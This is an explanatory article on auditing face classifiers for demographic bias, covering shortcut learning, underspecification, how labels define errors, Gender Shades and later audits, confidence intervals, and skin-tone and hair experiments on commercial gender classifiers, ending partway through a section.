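# Finding Out What a Face Classifier Relies On: Bias Audits and the Limits of Explanation

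## What a face classifier learns and why its reasons can be unknown

A face classifier is a model that takes a photograph of a face and assigns it a category or a score, such as female or male, smiling or not smiling, or an estimated age. Face recognition is a different task, in which a model decides whose face a photograph shows. Developers make face classifiers by training neural networks on large collections of labelled photographs. During training, the network learns a rule that connects picture to answer, instead of following one that a person wrote. The rule consists of millions of numerical settings, so nobody can simply read it off.

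A bias audit checks a face classifier for unfair differences between groups of people. The auditor counts the classifier's mistakes in each group and often tries to find what in the photographs causes them. Counting mistakes is fairly routine once good test photographs exist, but finding their cause is harder, partly because of how these models are trained.

### From photograph to answer

A colour photograph reaches the model as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. The system usually finds the face first and crops the picture around it, which *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes as the first step in automatic gender recognition. It then resizes the picture to a fixed size. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, an audit of a widely used set of celebrity photographs, Park and He (2026) resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, or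 150,528 numbers per face.

The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce a much shorter list, the embedding (512 numbers in ResNet-18, which Park and He used). A final layer computes a score as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, write these steps as z = g(x) and r = h(z), where x is the image, z the embedding and r the score. The model then chooses a category by comparing r with a threshold τ, for example answering "female" when r reaches τ. No step takes the person's race, age group or any other group membership as an input.

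Training sets the numbers inside g and h. For each batch of photographs, the training program runs the network, compares each score with the photograph's label, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the mismatch. It then adjusts each number in g and h slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the score and the label, so a correct score based on the shape of the jaw counts the same as one based on lipstick. Developers then check the model on held-out photographs, which they set aside at random from the collection, but this check also compares only answers with labels.

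### Target, label and cue

The target is the property that the classifier is supposed to identify. The label is the answer attached to each photograph, and it may record something else. In CelebA, which Park and He audited, each of the 202,599 photographs has 40 yes-or-no labels, including "Male". That label records how someone classified the person by appearance, and Park and He point out that the documentation contains little information about who did the classifying or how they handled doubtful cases. If the target is the person's own gender identity, a model could match every label in the collection and still be wrong about people whose looks misled the labeller. The label "Attractive" has a more serious problem, because high accuracy on it means only that the model's answers match the annotators' judgments.

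A cue is any property of the image that could change the model's output, such as lipstick, hair length or brightness. Some cues strongly predict the label. Across CelebA, the label for wearing lipstick has a correlation of −0.789 with "Male", where −1 would mean that every image has exactly one of the two labels. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the target.

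The task determines which property is the target and which is the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reverses the usual roles of gender and hair color. Its models had to detect blond hair, and the experimenters selected CelebA photographs so that gender could serve as a shortcut. The study also warns that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate, which limits what any score computed against them can show.

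### Three questions for an audit

An auditor can ask whether the model errs more often for some people than for others, what it relies on, and whether anyone could infer the target from a face. Evidence that answers one of these questions seldom answers the others.

*Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers, made unequal error a prominent question. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) shows how much the inequality can vary between products. It tested three gender classifiers on the same computer-generated faces with neutral descriptions. InsightFace classified 80.9% of the women and 87.5% of the men correctly, a gap of 6.6 points. The gap was 48.5 points for DeepFace (51.1% and 99.6%) and 2.1 points for FairFace (96.8% and 98.9%). Because the pictures were the same, the difference between the gaps must come from the classifiers. The figures don't show which features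 of the women's faces caused DeepFace's errors.

The same accuracy gap can have several causes. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must tell waterbirds from landbirds and does badly on landbirds photographed over water. The model may be relying on the whole background, or on one object in it, such as a boat. Or it may be relying on the bird, as it should, but do badly because landbirds over water are in flight and look small. The accuracy figures would be the same in all three cases, but a developer would have to fix each one differently.

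Whether a face contains information about the trait a classifier is trained to predict depends on the people and photographs, rather than on the model. A classifier can beat guessing by using grooming, pose or lighting, in which case its success reflects how people present themselves to a camera. Even for gender, which classifiers predict well, *Fairness through Feedback* finds the literature unclear about which facial features convey the information.

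### An invented example: the lipstick rule

Suppose a gender classifier has learned a single rule, which is to label a face female if it has lipstick and male otherwise. The model, the two groups and all the figures in the table are invented.

| People | Share wearing lipstick | Share the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Women, group A | 95% | 5% |
| Women, group B | 60% | 40% |
| Men, group A | 2% | 2% |
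| Men, group B | 2% | 2% |

The model misclassifies women of group B eight times as often as women of group A, a gap of 35 percentage points. Yet its only information about the groups comes from lipstick, and it treats any two faces with the same lips alike. Searching its inputs for a field named "group" would find nothing. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (2017) argues more generally that checking whether a model includes a sensitive feature does not settle whether it discriminates, even though it seems to.

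A careless test would also miss the gap. With equal numbers of women and men, the model misclassifies 3.5% of faces in group A and 21% in group B. If nine in ten test faces come from group A, the overall error is 5.25%, and the developer can report an accuracy of nearly 95%. Testing on more photographs from the same collection does not help, because they have the same nine-to-one mixture.

An auditor who finds the gap may not be able to determine its cause from the test results. Suppose that in the test set everyone with lipstick has long hair and everyone without it has short hair. A second model, which ignores lips and calls long-haired people female, then gives the same answer as the first on every photograph, so its error rates are also 5%, 40% and 2%. No statistic computed from these answers can distinguish the two models. They would give different answers only for a short-haired person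 with lipstick or a long-haired person without it, and the test set contains neither.

In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) trained a real gender classifier close to the invented one. They selected CelebA photographs for training so that 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not, then ranked 19 regions of the face and its accessories by the influence a heat map assigned to each. The lips ranked first. They also ranked first in a gender classifier trained on CelebA without this selection, but only thirteenth, on the same test photographs, in one trained on FairFace, a collection designed to be balanced by gender and race. The choice of training collection therefore seems to have changed the rule learned for the same task. This evidence is only suggestive, because a heat map shows only location, and the lips could rank high whether a model responds to lipstick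 or to the shape of the mouth.

### Shortcut learning

Researchers call the lipstick model's behaviour shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the term its current sense in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by defining a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They applied the term to several older observations, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching it.

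Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. A model can therefore sort the images by shape, number of white pixels or location, and all three rules work on new images made in the same way. A simple network trained on these images did well on such a test, but its performance fell to random guessing when the experimenters put the shapes in other places, so it had been relying on location. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, the type commonly used for photographs, could not have learned this shortcut, because its design makes location hard to use. Whether a model learns a shortcut therefore depends partly on the type of network, as well as on the training data.

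Shortcuts need not be visible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that image compression leaves in a file, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals. They assigned each kind of object one of 22 compression settings and recompressed a growing share of the training images accordingly. As that share grew, the trained networks became less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images compressed by the same scheme. A developer who had only the second test would have concluded that the models were improving. The experiment did not involve faces, but the mechanism does not depend on what the picture shows. An auditor who lists suspected cues by looking at photographs will not think of compression.

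### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that even an auditor who knows the training data and the shortcuts it allows cannot always predict which rule a model will learn. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns is more or less arbitrary.

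To show the effect, they trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices, such as the starting values of the network's settings. On ordinary test images the copies performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. This spread distinguishes underspecification from a plain defect in the data, which one would expect to harm all copies alike.

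Gaps between groups can vary in the same way. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing skin conditions, again differing only in the seed, varied more in accuracy within particular skin types than overall, so some copies would have looked less fair than others. This evidence is weaker, because the small number of test images could explain the variation for most skin types. The variation looked systematic only for type IV, on a scale that runs from light to dark (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

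Models with similar accuracy can disagree on many individual cases. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures ambiguity, roughly the share of test cases whose answer depends on which of several equally good models is used, and reports values of up to about 50%. An auditor's finding about what a face classifier relies on therefore applies only to the copy tested, and if the vendor retrains the model, even on the same photographs, somebody has to check again.

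### Observing and intervening

An auditor can observe, by comparing the model's outputs for existing photographs of faces with and without lipstick, or intervene, by changing only the lipstick in a photograph and running the model again. In the invented test set, observation shows the same pattern for the lipstick model and the hair model. Removing the lipstick from one long-haired face is enough to tell them apart, because the lipstick model's output changes from female to male and the hair model's stays the same. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) addresses the general problem of finding the least demanding intervention on which two models that fit the same observations disagree. Changing only the lipstick is hard in real photographs, since an edit to the lips can easily alter the skin around them.

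### Encoding and using

The same distinction applies inside the model. A model encodes a property if an observer can read it from the embedding, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained for the purpose. The model uses the property if changing the property in the embedding changes the output. Parikh and colleagues count a property as encoded if the observer can read it with better than chance accuracy, and they note that the result depends on the photographs used in the test as well as on the model.

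By that standard, the lipstick model encodes group membership. Suppose its embedding is a single number, 1 for lipstick and 0 for none, and we test it on equal numbers of women from groups A and B. An observer who guesses "A" for every 1 and "B" for every 0 correctly classifies 95% of group A and 40% of group B, or 67.5% overall, compared with 50% by chance. But the embedding contains no information about the groups except through lipstick. Changing the number from 1 to 0 flips the model's answer. An observer might mistake this for proof that the model uses group membership, but the edit changed only whether the embedding indicates lipstick.

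In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) took a classifier trained on one CelebA label, appended the other 39 labels to its embedding, and had the final layer ignore them. A probe could then read all 39 perfectly, but the classifier's predictions did not change. Although the construction is artificial, it shows that finding a property in the embedding does not prove that the answers depend on it, and that two models with identical answers to every photograph may still differ in what their embeddings contain. Medical imaging models can pick up a patient's protected characteristics from a scan. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) said it was unclear how anyone could establish that a model actually uses such information.

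## Stating the target and measuring errors by group

Every error rate in an audit depends on what the labels record. Gender labels can record what the people in the photographs say about themselves, the impression of someone who looked at the pictures, or a guess from each person's name.

### What counts as an error

A classifier can have three different error rates on the same pictures, depending on whether the labels come from people's own descriptions, strangers' impressions or first names. Suppose most strangers mistake a woman called Robin for a man. If the classifier answers "male", that counts as an error when the label records her own description, but as correct when it records strangers' impressions. If the label comes from her first name, the result depends on which gender the auditor's list of names assigns to Robin, whatever the photograph shows.

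An audit can measure how often a classifier contradicts people about their own gender only if those people have stated their gender themselves. *Face the Facts* (Owens, Freiburger and colleagues, 2024) used self-identified gender and race so that any harm it detected would fall on the groups it had measured. The drawback is that someone has to ask people how they identify, and the face databases used in the study contained only the answers "woman" and "man".

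Annotators' impressions are easier to gather, but annotators may rely on the same cues as the classifier. If both take short hair as the sign of a man, their shared mistakes count as correct answers. This can hide an error gap, a difference in error rate between groups, when women in one group more often have short hair. Labels based on names can create a gap that does not exist. If a list used to infer gender from names is wrong about 5% of people in Senegal and 1% of people in Finland, a perfect classifier would appear to err five times as often on Senegalese faces. Labels for sexual orientation and political views raise similar problems.

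Comparisons with self-description can also mislead. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) describes a study that ran gender software on Twitter profile pictures and compared the results with words such as "husband" or "mom" in the users' profiles. The results matched the profiles for 82% of 2,433 women and 86% of 2,033 men. Some of the mismatches may not be classifier errors, since a mother's profile picture can show her son.

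### The objection to automatic gender recognition

Keyes mainly objects that these systems infer gender from the body. Keyes examined 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition from 1995 to 2017 and found that 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two categories, 72.4% as something that cannot change, and 60.3% as something visible in the body. All three assumptions exclude transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at birth. A system with only two gender categories will also misclassify every non-binary person, however well its developers train it.

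Keyes argues that an error rate that falls disproportionately on one population is discrimination, even if every algorithm makes some errors and transgender people are a small part of the population. The effects of those errors depend, Keyes adds, on where people install the system. Some of the research papers propose controlling access to bathrooms and alerting an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters. For a transgender person, that alert could lead to a confrontation or a call to the police. Better accuracy would not meet this objection, because the system would still assign people a gender without asking them.

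The opposing view is that a classifier can predict onlookers' impressions of gender instead of identity. People treat others according to these impressions, so they are a reasonable target. An auditor can measure them by showing each photograph to several people, checking how often they agree, and counting the classifier as wrong when it differs from the majority. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used the gender classifier DeepFace to count the men and women in 8,100 computer-generated pictures, and describes the result as perceived gender presentation instead of self-identified gender. The people in these pictures do not exist, so nobody could ask them how they identify. One reviewer's impressions matched DeepFace's answers on 48 of 50 pictures but, as the study acknowledges, one reviewer is not enough to measure how often onlookers agree with one another.

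This defence works for research on impressions or on generated pictures. It is much weaker when a shop uses the output to address customers or a building uses it to open doors, because the output then stands for the person's own gender. Redefining the target as appearance would count the mistake about Robin as a correct answer without changing what happens to her.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers in April and May 2017. Two existing collections of test photographs were unsuitable because they contained mostly people with lighter skin, so a classifier could score well on either while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru estimated that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection, and 86.2% of those in Adience, a collection made for testing gender and age classifiers.

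The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had relatively many women, and the countries together gave a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The gender labels recorded whether people were perceived as women or men, based on their names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance. The companies' documentation did not make clear whether their products were meant to report gender identity or biological sex.

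The table gives the percentage of each group that each product mislabelled.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The overall figures hide most of this variation. Darker women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but at least 61% of each product's errors. Separate tables for gender and for skin type would also have hidden part of the pattern, since Face++ made almost no errors on darker men.

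Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which normally means the share of wrong answers among all faces that received a given label. Their numbers instead fit the share of each group that the product mislabelled. Among the South African portraits, for example, Microsoft's product mislabelled no men, so every darker face it labelled female belonged to a woman. The usual definition would give an error rate of 0% for darker women, but the paper gives 23.8%.

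The gap in error rates between women and men also depends on the threshold for answering "female" or "male", which customers could not change in any of the three products. Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of all women and 0.7% of all men. A threshold more favourable to "female" would have reduced the errors on women but increased those on men. Part of the gap may therefore come from a setting that the company could change without retraining the model.

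The photographs could also have caused the differences, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where 346 of the 437 members had darker skin and 91 had lighter skin. The products still mislabelled between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker women, compared with at most 1.6% of lighter women or lighter men. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the comparison includes only about 27 lighter women. Even with no errors among 27 faces, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

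The companies updated their products after the audit and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which cites a 2019 follow-up audit. Microsoft and IBM later withdrew their gender classifiers from public use, so Owens and colleagues could not test them.

### A later audit with self-identified gender

Owens and colleagues collected 1,492 faces from seven databases made for psychological research. The people pictured identified themselves as women or men and as Asian, Black, Latinx, white or multiracial, and all had neutral expressions. Between December 2022 and May 2023, the researchers ran the pictures through four systems. Amazon Rekognition labelled 98.39% correctly, Kairos 96.31%, Face++ 93.23% and Deepface 72.53%.

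Deepface labelled only 20.22% of Black women correctly and called the rest men. Black women had the highest error rate of any group in all four systems. Among women, accuracy differed by race in every system by more than chance would explain. Among men, the researchers found no such difference in Deepface, Kairos or Rekognition, and Face++ made no errors.

These percentages leave out faces that a system failed to find. Face++ found no face in 15 of the pictures, and 13 of those showed women. An audit that drops such pictures without reporting them can understate a gap between groups, because the system didn't classify those people correctly either.

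### How certain is a gap?

Kairos mislabelled 16 of 180 Black women and 6 of 151 Black men, or 8.9% and 4.0%. The women's rate is more than twice the men's, but both rest on few errors. A confidence interval shows how much a rate could vary through the chance selection of faces. For an observed rate p among n faces, the Wilson method gives the limits

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

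where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. If an auditor drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Group | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 16 of 180 | 8.9% | 5.5% to 14.0% |
| Black men | 6 of 151 | 4.0% | 1.8% to 8.4% |

The gap is 4.9 percentage points. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives an interval for the gap of −0.6 to 10.4 points, so these figures alone do not rule out equal error rates. With four times as many faces and the same rates, the interval would run from about 2 to 8 points and exclude zero. The evidence for a difference by race among women is stronger. If Kairos were equally accurate on women of every race, differences as large as those observed would occur in only about 3 of 1,000 samples.

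The intervals account only for chance variation in which faces were sampled. They assume that the faces are a random sample of the people the auditor cares about, but volunteers photographed for psychology experiments are hardly a random sample. The intervals also don't account for wrong labels.

### Face averaging

Owens and colleagues also looked for what the misclassified faces had in common, using face averaging, a method psychologists use to study people's stereotypes about faces. Software marks 106 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and warps every face in a set so that its points line up with those of one chosen face. It then averages the colours at each position to produce a composite, a slightly blurred image of a face that belongs to no real person.

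The researchers made separate composites of the correctly and incorrectly labelled faces for each system, gender and racial group. The Black women whom Kairos labelled as men looked darker on average than those it labelled as women, and the Black men it labelled as women looked lighter than those it labelled correctly. Both differences would be expected if the classifier used darker skin as a sign that a face was male. Owens and colleagues also noticed differences in facial hair and face roundness.

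The composite of misclassified Black men contains only six faces, so each contributes a sixth of the picture. Suppose that skin brightness varies between men with a standard deviation of 20 (an invented figure) on a scale from 0 to 255. The average of six randomly chosen men would then have a standard deviation of 20/√6, or about 8, compared with less than 2 for the average of the 145 men whom Kairos labelled correctly. A difference of 10 between the two composites would be visible but could easily arise by chance. An auditor can check this by repeatedly drawing six men at random from all 151 and counting how often their average is at least as light as the composite.

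Larger groups would not remove every problem. The pictures of Black men came from five databases. If one database used brighter lighting and supplied several of the six pictures, the composite would look lighter because of the lighting, not the men's skin. A composite also shows every average difference between two sets of faces, including differences that had no effect on the classifier.

Composites can nevertheless be persuasive. In two experiments, Owens and colleagues showed people the Kairos results as a table of counts and as four composites, as if they came from two companies. Participants rated each system from 1 (very biased) to 7 (very unbiased). A sample of 223 Black participants gave average ratings of 4.09 for the table and 3.61 for the composites. A more general, mostly white sample of 228 people rated the two similarly. Unlike the table, the composites did not show that one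 portrait represented six people and another 164.

### Current error gaps

Several newer accuracy figures for gender classifiers come from researchers who use them to count women and men in generated pictures. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) checked three classifiers on 1,832 generated faces, using the gender requested in the prompt as the label. FairFace and CLIP labelled more than 99% correctly and DeepFace 93%. Yet DeepFace was right about only half of the generated women in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, so a classifier's error rate on one collection is a poor guide to its error rate on another. Differences in the pictures, software version or face cropping could explain the disagreement. Image generators may also draw women and men in unusually stereotyped ways, which would make them easier to classify than people in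 photographs.

Women do not always have the higher error rate. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) used the FairFace collection of photographs to test models that answer questions about images in text. Some model families made more errors on women, and others made more on men. For attractiveness, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that a classifier mislabelled 22.7% of female faces and 9.3% of male faces. The error rate was 24% for middle-aged faces and 8% for young ones, while differences between racial groups were not significant.

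The largest regular tests are of age estimation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs them on millions of photographs from immigration and arrest records. Age is convenient to audit because the records give a number to compare with each estimate. The usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. In April 2025, *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reported mean errors for people aged 14 to 30 in good-quality photographs, ranging from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. The groups are less certain than the ages because NIST uses country of birth as a substitute for ethnicity.

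*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) found that no developer's software was best for everyone, and that the ranking changed with sex, region of birth, age and image quality. The gaps seem to be shrinking, as Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported after NIST published new results in May 2026. In an age check, a false negative occurs when the software judges someone who is old enough to be too young. One of the new systems, from Entrust, had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. Men fared worse here, although NIST had found in 2024 that error rates were almost always higher for female faces. The same software could show both patterns if it tends to overestimate women's ages, because it would then turn away fewer women but let through more girls.

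Some of the best-known figures on demographic gaps come from tests of face recognition, not classification. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* mentions NIST's recognition results alongside *Gender Shades*, but the two measure different kinds of mistakes. A false positive in recognition means that the software has confused two people, which doesn't show whether a classifier would get either person's gender or age right. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that gaps persist in recognition too. A lesson that does apply to classifiers comes from NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which explains that poor photography can itself create a gap, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or when nobody adjusts it for very tall or short people.

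### What a gap leaves open

Any cue that differs between two groups could cause a gap in their error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru doubted that darker skin alone explained their results, and suggested that it might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs. *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (Krishnan, 2025) lists other explanations from earlier research, including age, hair length, facial hair and similar face shapes among Black women and Black men. Researchers have since tested the effects of skin tone and hair by altering them in photographs. When NIST reported differences in age estimation in 2014, it warned that the results "do not determine cause" and that it had not studied the effect of cosmetics.

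The arithmetic shows why so many explanations fit. For a group g, the overall error rate is

E(g) = Σ P(c | g) × e(c, g),

where the sum runs over the possible values c of a cue, P(c | g) is the share of the group's photographs with that value, and e(c, g) is the error rate on those photographs. Two groups can have different overall rates because the classifier errs more on one of them even when the cue is the same, or only because the cue is more common in one of them. In the invented lipstick example, e is the same for both groups of women, and the whole gap comes from how many of them wear lipstick.

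An auditor who has recorded a suspected cue can therefore compare the groups at each value of that cue. If the gap disappears, the cue could be the cause, but so could any other that usually accompanies it, as long hair accompanied lipstick in the invented test set. Recording more cues helps only while enough faces remain in each category. Kairos mislabelled 16 Black women, and dividing them into two hair lengths and two skin tones would leave an average of four errors per category.

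## Changing or removing a suspected cue in real photographs

Changing a suspected cue in a photograph, instead of sorting faces by it, lets an auditor compare each face with itself, so differences between people, such as age or jaw shape, don't confound the comparison. But it is hard to change the cue without changing anything else.

### IBM's test of its own classifier

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, used this method to investigate the high error rate that *Gender Shades* had found for darker-skinned women. They worked at IBM Research, and IBM's gender classifier was one of the three products in that audit, so their employer had a stake in the result. They concluded that skin type did not drive the gap, and pointed instead to the lips, eyes and cheeks, including makeup.

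The benchmark's terms of use kept the team from using it directly, so they collected 1,204 portraits of members of the same six parliaments and sorted them by hand into darker-skinned and lighter-skinned groups. The August 2018 version of Watson, IBM's commercial service, correctly labelled 82.5% of the 212 darker-skinned women, 98.5% of the 296 lighter-skinned women, and more than 99% of the men in both groups. Watson also returned a score between 0 and 1 for each face, with anything above 0.5 counting as male. With these scores, this kind of test can detect effects too small to change the answer.

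### Lightening and darkening the skin

The team converted each photograph to a format that stores a pixel's luminance, or brightness, separately from its colour. Skin pixels in darker and lighter faces had nearly the same colour values and differed mainly in luminance, so the team edited only luminance.

The paper's quicker method is to find the most common luminance among the skin pixels, choose a new value for it, and add the difference, δ, to the picture. As described, the procedure adds δ to every pixel, including those of the hair, lips and background, so it is closer to adjusting the brightness of the whole photograph than to changing the skin. The contrast between the lips and the skin stays the same, except where a new value would fall below 0 or above 255 and the program clips it to that limit.

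The slower method, optimal transport, adjusts the skin's luminance values to match the distribution in another person's face, while keeping the picture as close to the original as possible. In effect, the darkest pixel receives the darkest value from the target face, the next darkest receives the next, and so on. The results look more realistic, but each took 30 seconds to a minute to compute, so the team used only ten target faces.

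For each darker-skinned woman, they averaged Watson's scores over her lightened pictures and compared the average with her original score. They did the same with darkened pictures of lighter-skinned women. In the table, a negative change means a shift towards "female".

| Group and edit | Mean change in score, 95% interval | Faces whose score moved by more than 0.1 | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
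| Darker women, lightened by shifting | −0.013 to 0.015 | 13.4% | 5 of 212 became correct |
| Darker women, lightened by transport | −0.071 to −0.003 | 23.4% | 9 of 212 became correct |
| Lighter women, darkened by shifting | −0.010 to 0.001 | 3.7% | 0 of 296 became wrong |
| Lighter women, darkened by transport | −0.035 to 0.016 | 7.9% | 2 of 296 became wrong |

### Is skin type ruled out?

Muthukumar and colleagues read these figures as showing that skin type has a minimal effect. But the classifier had already labeled about 175 of the 212 women correctly (82.5%), so lightening could correct only the remaining 37 or so errors. It corrected five of them (roughly 14%) by one method and nine (24%) by the other. If lightening caused no new errors, the accuracy gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women would shrink from 16 percentage points to about 14 or 12.

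The average change in score has the same weakness. A woman with a score of 0.01 can move only 0.01 further towards "female", however strongly the classifier responds to skin. The interval for the more realistic edit excludes zero and has a midpoint of −0.037. If that whole change came from the 37 mislabelled women, their scores fell by about 0.21 on average. The other three intervals include zero, but rises and falls in individual scores can cancel in the mean. Shifting the luminance, for example, moved about 28 darker-skinned women's scores by more than 0.1.

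Averaging over each woman's lightened pictures may also hide some label changes. The shifted set contained every degree of lightening, including slight ones, so a woman whose label changed only under strong lightening might not count as corrected.

The best evidence for the team's conclusion is that scores barely changed for women whom Watson had labelled male with scores above 0.9. Even this is less decisive than it looks, because many classifiers turn a raw score a into a final one with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which flattens out near 0 and 1. Halving a from 8 to 4 lowers the final score only from 0.9997 to 0.982. An auditor who can obtain raw scores should compare those instead.

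A year later, *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, 2019) repeated the edits on DEX, an open-source gender classifier. This time both intervals for darker-skinned women excluded zero (−0.031 to −0.0005 for shifting, −0.051 to −0.007 for transport). Lightening corrected DEX's errors on 8 or 10 of the 177 women, depending on the edit. DEX had been 78.0% accurate on this group, so lightening corrected 21% or 26% of its roughly 39 errors. Darkening the lighter-skinned women by transport produced 6 new errors among 271 faces, where DEX had originally made about 9. The test left out faces on which the face detector had failed, which were 16.5% of the darker-skinned women and 8.4% of the lighter-skinned women.

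The 2019 paper still calls the effect minimal, but its abstract offers only "initial evidence" that skin type alone is not the driver. The paper also says that the edited pictures are not always realistic and that the edits can exaggerate or suppress the original lighting.

Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) found evidence of a larger role for skin tone in *Beyond Skin Tone*. They used an image generator to recreate 30,000 celebrity photographs with lighter or darker skin, then ran four gender classifiers on the results. Lighter skin made all four more likely to classify a face as female. Amazon's accuracy on men fell from 94.82% to 90.66% when their skin was lightened, and its error rate on women rose from 0.33% to 1.16% when their skin was darkened. Changing the skin's hue between red and yellow had little effect on gender classification.

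Thong and colleagues compared each edited face with an unedited face rebuilt by the same generator, so flaws common to both could not cause the difference in results. They warn that their method works less well for features that occur together in its training pictures. If lighter-skinned people in those pictures wear more makeup, the generator may add makeup when it lightens the skin. In an earlier study using generated faces, Balakrishnan and colleagues found effects of hair length but not of skin colour.

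The simple luminance edits and the generator have different faults, but wherever the effect is clear, lighter skin moves answers towards "female". Skin tone therefore probably affects at least some of these classifiers. For Watson and DEX, the edits leave most of the errors on darker-skinned women unexplained, but this does not show that skin type doesn't matter.

### Hair length

Most of the darker-skinned women whom Watson classified as male had short hair. Muthukumar and colleagues labelled every woman's hair as short or long and computed Watson's accuracy for each combination of skin tone and hair length.

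| Women | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned | 75% | 92% | 72% |
| Lighter-skinned | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

Short hair goes with lower accuracy in both groups and is more common among the darker-skinned women. To see how much of the gap this difference in hair could account for, an auditor can recompute the averages as if both groups had the same mix. With the actual mixes, the table gives

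darker-skinned: 0.72 × 75 + 0.28 × 92 = 79.8%

lighter-skinned: 0.46 × 90 + 0.54 × 99.5 = 95.1%,

a gap of about 15 points. If only 46% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, their accuracy would be

0.46 × 75 + 0.54 × 92 = 84.2%,

and the gap would be about 11 points. The answer depends somewhat on whose mix the auditor uses. Giving the lighter-skinned women the darker-skinned women's mix instead lowers their accuracy to 92.7% and leaves a gap of about 13 points.

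Most of the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women therefore remains when hair length is the same, at 15 points for short hair and 7.5 for long. Short hair is also associated with a larger drop for darker-skinned women (17 points) than for lighter-skinned women (9.5 points). A classifier that relied only on hair length would show the same drop for both groups.

The calculation is approximate because the paper's published figures do not match exactly. The hair table implies an overall accuracy of 79.8% for darker-skinned women, but the paper reports 82.5%. For lighter-skinned women, the two figures are 95.1% and 98.5%. The hair table implies that about 43 darker-skinned women were mislabelled and the overall accuracy implies 37, while the text gives 33, of whom 29 had short hair. These differences are too large to be caused by rounding, but they might be caused by different versions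 of the service or by faces missing from some of the counts.

Even with perfectly accurate data, reweighting would not prove that hair length causes errors, because short-haired women in these parliaments may also be older, wear less makeup or have a different hair texture.

### Cropping out the hair

Editing hair convincingly was too difficult with the tools of 2018, so the team removed it by cropping each portrait to the face. Because they could not restrict Watson's gender service to such a small area, they built new classifiers.

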